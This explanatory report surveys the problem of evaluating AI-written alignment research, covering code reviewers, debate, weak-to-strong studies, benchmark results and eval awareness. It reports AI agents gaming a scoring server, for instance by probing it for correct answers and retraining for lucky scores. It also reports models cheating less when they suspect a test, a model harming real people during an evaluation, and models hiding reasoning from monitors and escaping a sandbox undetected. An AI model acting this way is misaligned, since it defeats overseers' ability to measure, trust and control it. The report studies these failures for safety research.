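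Training could make the problem worse. A model rewarded when the reviewer approves its code may learn to write code that hides bugs from the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean way to measure this, so they compare how often the reviewer finds useful problems in AI-written and human-written changes. A growing gap would be a warning sign. But a drop in comments on AI-written code could mean either that the code is improving or that its bugs are getting harder to find.

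A reviewer model from a different developer might catch some mistakes that Codex misses, although models trained on similar data will share some weaknesses. Tests that run the code are more independent, because a crash does not depend on any model's judgment.

### False alarms and missed bugs

OpenAI deliberately chose a reviewer that raises fewer false alarms, even though it misses more bugs. It reasoned that engineers would stop using a reviewer that wasted their time. For each possible comment, the reviewer should weigh:

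value = P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P(correct) is the chance that the comment is right, and P(incorrect) the chance that it is wrong. C_saved is the cost a correct comment would save, C_verification is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the extra damage an incorrect one does.

Suppose a bug would take an hour to fix later, a comment takes ten minutes to check, and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of damage. The comment is worth making if its chance of being correct is above 37.5 percent. If the bug could instead ruin a month of work, or about 10,000 minutes, that threshold falls to about 0.3 percent.

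A reviewer tuned for everyday bugs will therefore not report suspicions that would deserve attention in safety-critical work. OpenAI lets developers adjust this balance, and it uses a different standard for automatic checks that supply training rewards. These checks can raise more false alarms because no engineer has to read them, and they can use extra information about the task. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one checker for both purposes risks making it bad at both.

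Checking a comment can take much longer than ten minutes. Trębacz (2025), in a talk with the same title, described several cases in which a comment on her own code looked wrong but proved right after an hour's investigation. Very experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer also found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. Confirming a bug may still be easier than finding it, but it can take enough time and knowledge to create a new bottleneck.

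### When people rely on the reviewer

Trębacz said people were already starting to rely on the reviewer and could assume that code it approved was safe to release. Relying on it may be reasonable for ordinary bugs but still increase the number of unusual ones.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 changes contain a serious bug. A careful engineer working alone catches half of these bugs and leaves 50. If an AI reviewer catches 60 first and the engineer stays careful, the engineer catches half of the remaining 40 and leaves 20. If the engineer relies on the reviewer and catches only a fifth of the remaining bugs, 32 are left, which is still fewer than the 50 left by the engineer alone.

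But suppose that 20 of the original 100 bugs are of a kind the AI reviewer never recognises. The careful engineer leaves 10 of these, while the less careful one leaves 16. The total has fallen from 50 to 32, but the number of this kind has risen by 60 percent. If this kind includes the most dangerous bugs, the company may be worse off.

Chen and Stratton's records show that AI reviewers had not replaced human reviewers by August 2026. OpenAI's detailed figures are from 2025, and newer models may find more bugs. But newer models also write more complicated code, so the number of missed bugs may not fall even if reviewers improve.

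### Debate and recursive assistance

Some methods try to make AI reviewers useful even when people cannot judge their reports directly. In debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a person or weaker model decides which is right. Each system can win by exposing the other's mistakes, and the hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. A debate can also narrow a long argument to a single disputed step, so the judge only has to check that step.

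In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help. AI judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. This is good evidence that debate helps people who lack information, but a judge who cannot understand the evidence may gain much less from seeing it.

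Recursive assistance breaks an evaluation into smaller ones. To judge a long report, a person might ask one assistant whether the statistics are sound and another whether the code matches the description. If the person cannot judge those answers either, more assistants can help check them, until each remaining question is simple enough for a person to judge. Developers can also use each generation of trusted assistants to help people evaluate and train the next.

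Both methods have trouble with arguments whose flaws nobody can locate. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater could make a long argument that contains a mistake, without knowing where the mistake is. The honest debater may be confident that the conclusion is false but unable to point to a bad step. The judge then has no simple question to settle, and breaking the argument into smaller pieces does not help if every piece looks plausible.

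Engels and colleagues (2025) used games between AI models to estimate how often weaker models can oversee stronger ones, either directly or through a chain of models. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where the stronger of two chess players would score about 91 percent, the estimated success rate was 51.7 percent for debate but only 10 percent for finding hidden backdoors in code. The games had known answers, so these rates may not carry over to research, but they suggest that how well oversight works depends heavily on the task.

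### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge research when no single flaw is decisive. The models read two AI safety research proposals and chose the one they thought experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers.

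For the test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers reviewed each set, first alone and then in pairs, and could revise their scores after discussion. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart.

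Before this selection, the researchers' first preferences matched one another's only 53 percent of the time, close to chance. Discussion and a focus on confident judgements raised agreement to 68 percent, and keeping only clear differences raised it further. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading the proposal.

Agreement is not the same as correctness, but a simple model connects them. If two experts each choose the better proposal with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, then:

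agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 53 percent would mean that each expert is right about 62 percent of the time, and agreement of 77 percent would raise that to about 87 percent. But experts who share a mistaken belief about what makes research valuable could agree more often and still be wrong. The low initial agreement is evidence that people cannot easily recognise good alignment research, at least when they have little time and the proposals are of similar quality.

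The models scored between about 41 and 60 percent. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only slightly. Its score rose from 48 percent with little reasoning to 60 percent with the most, but extra reasoning did not consistently help the other models.

The models erred partly because they judged the wrong quality. They saw the same instructions as the researchers, which said not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question. But when both proposals answered the same question, this consideration appeared to drive 42 percent of the models' choices. Removing the question raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69 percent accuracy. Baig and colleagues also found that reversing the order of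 two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The models used few tokens, could not search the web and had no discussion stage. More time and better tools might improve both sets of judgements, so the 17-point gap is a poor guide to what either group could do at its best.

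Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. In mathematics and coding, developers can use proofs and tests to correct a model many times during training. But to train a model to judge safety proposals, a company would have to start with the verdicts of experts who often disagree.

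## Relying on systems whose work cannot be checked directly

A company that cannot tell whether a safety proposal is good can still try to decide how far to trust the system that wrote it. It can train and test an automated researcher on work people can judge, then rely on it for work they cannot judge if it does well. Patients do something similar when they trust a diagnosis because of the doctor's training and record.

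### Evaluating the output or the process

Carlsmith distinguishes between output-focused evaluation, which examines a piece of work, and process-focused evaluation, which examines how the work was produced. For example, a reader can evaluate a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by looking into its peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it.

Most judgements combine evidence about the work itself with evidence about whoever produced it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent. This is good evidence only because few suspects could invent such a story. A superintelligence could do so easily, so its alibi would be much weaker evidence. A manager's checks may catch accidental bugs but not bugs that a programmer has hidden on purpose. The checks are still good enough if the manager has strong evidence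 that the programmer is honest.

People who read a colleague's paper usually have reason to think the colleague was trying to get things right. They have less reason to think this about an AI system, especially if its training rewarded it for getting people's approval. Even people who evaluate each other's research well may therefore find AI research of the same quality harder to evaluate.

Developers can collect evidence about an AI system by studying its behaviour. Suppose people can judge answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. Carlsmith suggests training the system on level 1 and testing it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it would also do well on level 3.

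The test is most informative on problems where the correct answer differs from the one the raters would prefer. Suppose students rated the level 1 answers and professors can check the level 2 answers. The professors could pick 20 level 2 problems whose correct answers most students would reject. The system would get most of them right if it had learned physics and most of them wrong if it had learned to please students.

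Developers can also look inside the system. If they could tell what it was trying to do, they could trust some work they could not follow. Current tools fall well short of this, but Carlsmith thinks that even ruling out certain kinds of deception would help. He also limits his goal to an automated researcher as good as the best human experts, rather than one far beyond them. The work people cannot check would differ less from the work they can check with such a system than with a far more capable one.

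### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns and colleagues turned this idea into an experiment in 2023 and called it weak-to-strong generalisation. A weak model labels a set of examples, and a stronger model trains on those labels without seeing the correct answers. The weak model stands in for people, and the stronger model stands in for a system more capable than they are. The researchers have the correct answers, so they can check whether the stronger model learned the task or the weak model's mistakes.

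The measure of success is performance gap recovered, the score that Anthropic's nine agents later tried to raise. It is the fraction of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and a ceiling that the student closes. The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher's accuracy is 65 percent and the ceiling is 85 percent, a student that reaches 80 percent scores 0.75. A student that reaches only 60 percent, below its teacher, scores −0.25. The score is unstable when the gap is small. If the ceiling were 70 percent, one extra point of accuracy would raise the score by 0.2.

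Burns and colleagues found that strong models trained on labels from weaker models usually outperformed those weaker models. But with simple training on the labels, they still fell well short of strong models trained on correct labels. The models are now several generations old, so the exact results are mainly of historical interest.

A student can outperform its teacher because some mistakes are hard to imitate. Suppose the teacher marks 1,000 solutions as right or wrong and makes 200 mistakes. If the mistakes are random, no rule predicts them, and the student does best by learning what makes a solution right. Its accuracy can then rise above the teacher's 80 percent. But if all 200 mistakes come from approving wrong solutions that are long and confident, a strong student can learn that habit too, because training rewards it for matching the teacher's marks. A student that matched them perfectly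 would also be 80 percent accurate.

People's mistakes about difficult research are probably at least partly systematic, so a good result with a teacher that makes random mistakes would not be very reassuring.

### Anthropic's nine agents

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave this problem to the nine research agents mentioned earlier, which were copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The agents sent the predictions to a server that returned the share of the gap recovered.

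Two human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000. With the teacher and ceiling in the example above, those scores would correspond to about 70 and 84 percent accuracy. The agents worked far more hours than the two people, and Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments may make up for weaker judgement about which ideas are promising.

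One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, searched the strong model's internal activity, without using labels, for a pattern that separated true answers from false ones. It then gave more weight to examples on which the pattern agreed with the teacher. The researchers spent far less time checking such methods than they would have spent inventing them. They suggest also training agents to make their work easy to follow, so that later methods don't become too strange to check.

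The agents also raised their scores in ways that did not solve the problem. Besides skipping the teacher and running the code they were meant to assess, they trained models from many random starting points and kept the luckiest. They extracted correct answers from the server by changing their answer to a single test question, resubmitting everything and seeing whether the score went up. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours of work.

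The winning score of 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated, even though the cheating entries were disqualified. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the honest methods were still competing on their test scores.

As a fairer test, the researchers applied two methods from the chat task to new tasks, adjusting their settings but not their design. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in checking mathematics and 0.47 in checking code, which was still twice the human result. The other method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but worsened performance on code. This method relied on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

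Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using its normal training systems. The score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's announcement calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78. They suspect they did a poor job of drawing out the larger model's knowledge. They tested only one method, so the result is weak evidence either way.

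The agents in the experiment also improved their methods with the help of a server that had the correct answers. Nobody could build such a server for research that people cannot judge, which is the situation the experiment was meant to imitate. Anthropic hopes to develop a method on tasks with known answers and then use it on tasks without them, such as training Claude to plan research projects. The results in mathematics make this more plausible, but the mixed results on code show that a method can fail on a new task, and without correct answers people might not notice the failure.

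### Ten failures that people could measure

A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covers the ten kinds of measurable misbehaviour mentioned earlier, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 designed training methods for a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

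The agents competed on three to five public benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. They then combined these shares with a geometric mean:

combined score = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_n)^(1/n)

Here s₁ to s_n are the shares for the n benchmarks. A method that closed 0.6 of the distance on each of three benchmarks would score 0.6. One that closed 0.9 of it on two benchmarks and none on the third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 0.6. This scoring discouraged agents from ignoring some benchmarks to do well on others.

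The leading method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, their methods did not carry over in this way.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help them.

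Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so a company could afford this trial and error even if the average human idea was better.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had trained the same model again, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, though Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

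The study also came closer to real use than the April experiment had. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This early version had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, its alignment score in Petri was 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The winning dataset had only about 2,400 examples.

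These results are impressive, but only for problems that people already know how to recognise. People chose the benchmarks, inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model answers from each candidate before accepting it. The agents could then try hundreds of ideas because a computer could rank them. If the task were to decide whether we can learn anything about a large model from an experiment on a much smaller one, people would have no agreed answers to inspect and no reliable way to choose the best of 150 attempts.

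Even when benchmarks exist, they can miss abilities lost in fixing a failure. The winning methods for all ten failures lowered scores on an instruction-following test, in half of the cases by 9.5 to 12 points. The study's check for lost abilities let these methods through because it had too few questions to reliably catch drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues add that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to measure. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive.

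### From checkable to uncheckable work

No experiment can directly measure how accurate a system is on work that nobody can check. People can test the system on level 2 work and extrapolate to level 3, but they cannot score its level 3 answers to confirm the extrapolation. The pattern across levels 1 and 2 might not hold at level 3, for example if the system relies on familiar methods for the first two levels but needs unfamiliar ones for the third.

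Defenders can reply that people often extrapolate successfully and can test how well extrapolation works. Researchers can withhold information from the people who train a system, then use that information to check the result. For example, non-specialists might train a system to answer medical questions while doctors, who know the answers, score it. Researchers could repeat this in law, physics and programming. If training on easier work almost always carried over to harder work, there would be good reason to expect the same in the next case. If it often failed, the failures might reveal warning signs.

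Some answers also become available later. An agent could give its opinion on a conjecture, and a computer might formally prove or disprove it a month later. People could not check each opinion when the agent gave it, but the agent's track record would show how reliable its opinions were. This would work less well for questions about AI systems that do not exist yet.

Another reason for optimism, according to Carlsmith, is that alignment researchers will not have to solve this problem alone. Companies also want AI systems that can design products or look for cancer treatments, and much of that work is hard to evaluate too, so they will have a strong financial motive to find better ways to evaluate it. Carlsmith warns that those methods may come too late, because companies may automate AI research well before biology. A mistake in a business plan is also easier to survive than a mistake in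 the argument for releasing a dangerous system.

He proposes starting with the parts of alignment research that experiments can settle. Large numbers of automated researchers could test ways of overseeing AI, study how training carries over to new tasks, and build better tools for looking inside models. People could use the results to decide how far to trust AI systems on conceptual questions. The two Anthropic studies make the experimental work look realistic, but people would still have to decide when the evidence is good enough to justify that trust.

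Relying on work that people cannot check becomes much harder if the system is scheming. Carlsmith accepts that the test with difficulty levels does not work on a model that deliberately misleads its developers about how it will generalise. Such a model could answer every checkable question correctly and sabotage only the answers that nobody can check. Its record would then be the same as an honest model's, however many questions people asked.

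### The argument behind the experiments

A company might try to judge only the results of AI-written research, not the research itself. It could let agents invent new ways to train safe AI systems, run experiments on the trained systems, and keep the methods that work. *Automation collapse*, a forum post, argues that this leaves people with much the same job as before.

Suppose the agents propose 1,000 training methods, and the company accepts any method whose models pass a set of 50 tests. Nobody has to understand the methods, but someone has to argue that unsafe models would fail the tests, because otherwise passing them is not good evidence of safety. The agents, the tests and the acceptance rule together form one large method for producing safe AI, which people designed and have to justify.

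| Who designs the training method | What people check | What they need in order to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| People, with AI filling in details | The design | A reason to think that no AI-written detail can make it unsafe |
| AI agents | How the trained systems perform in experiments | A reason to think that an unsafe system would fail |
| AI agents | The agents' reasoning as well as the experiments | The ability to follow and judge that reasoning |

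The "collapse" in the title means that the plan in the middle row needs the same kind of scrutiny as the plan above it. The company can avoid this by having people check the agents' reasoning, as in the bottom row, but people must then judge difficult AI-written arguments again.

Justifying the tests could be difficult. People may make the same mistake however often the agents rephrase a question. As in debate, a model may also be unable to point to the flaw in a bad argument. An agent may even produce misleading evidence against a safe model. For instance, it could try thousands of rewordings of an innocent request until it found one that made the model misbehave. The company would then have to work out whether the model would misbehave like that in normal use.

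But the post calls the collapse "not necessarily bad", since automation could still make progress much faster. One argument for a good set of tests can cover 1,000 methods or a million, so people would have far less to read.

A commenter on the post wrote that whenever people learn about a system by running it, they need an argument for why those observations support their conclusion, though this argument may sometimes be trivial. For example, a company that wants a faster program needs almost no argument for relying on timing tests. It needs a much better argument to infer from 50 good test results that a model will never attack its users. *Automation collapse* recommends writing that argument down before the automated work begins, then asking whether a simpler plan with less automation would do as well.

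### Models that suspect a test

Most evidence about a system's behaviour comes from tests, and current models often suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The 96 percent figure alone does not show that the tests make the model look safer than it is. If the model suspected a test just as often in real use, it could not use its suspicion to tell tests from real use. Test results become misleading when a model suspects a test much more often during tests than during ordinary work, and behaves differently when it does. The ideal, which cheema calls evaluation invariance, is that a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic asks for this in its published principles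 for Claude.

One small experiment suggests that a recent model cheats less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt opened by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task, but a company that saw only the 7 percent figure would badly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats on that task without the added line.

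The OpenAI paper *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its results, and the correct purpose shifted them in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

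For these models and tasks, the safety tests made behaviour look worse than it was. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use directly, which seems better than counting how often models mention tests. But measuring this gap requires someone to recognise good and bad decisions in real use. If people cannot judge a model's research, they would not know whether it had become worse outside the test. The study also cannot rule out that a future model with a hidden goal would behave differently from these six.

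A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real people during a UK AISI test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than bad behaviour, which they advise evaluators to count as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

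Developers can also look for evidence outside tests. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about any attempts by a model to subvert its developers. These are that training did not reward such attempts, that strong tests found no tendency towards them, that the model never made one while working inside the company, and that the developer could detect subversive reasoning if it occurred. A model's suspicion that it is being tested mainly weakens the second claim. The others draw on training records, ordinary work and the text in which the model reasons before it acts.

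The reasoning text that models write may be losing its value as evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's post, found that many properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. One of these properties is models' need to write down their working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

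UK AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version of the test, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. UK AISI tested a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off, and the 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. A newer model, which UK AISI identifies only by a code name, succeeded in 32 percent of its attempts. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. UK AISI considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the rise in undetected escapes will reverse by itself.
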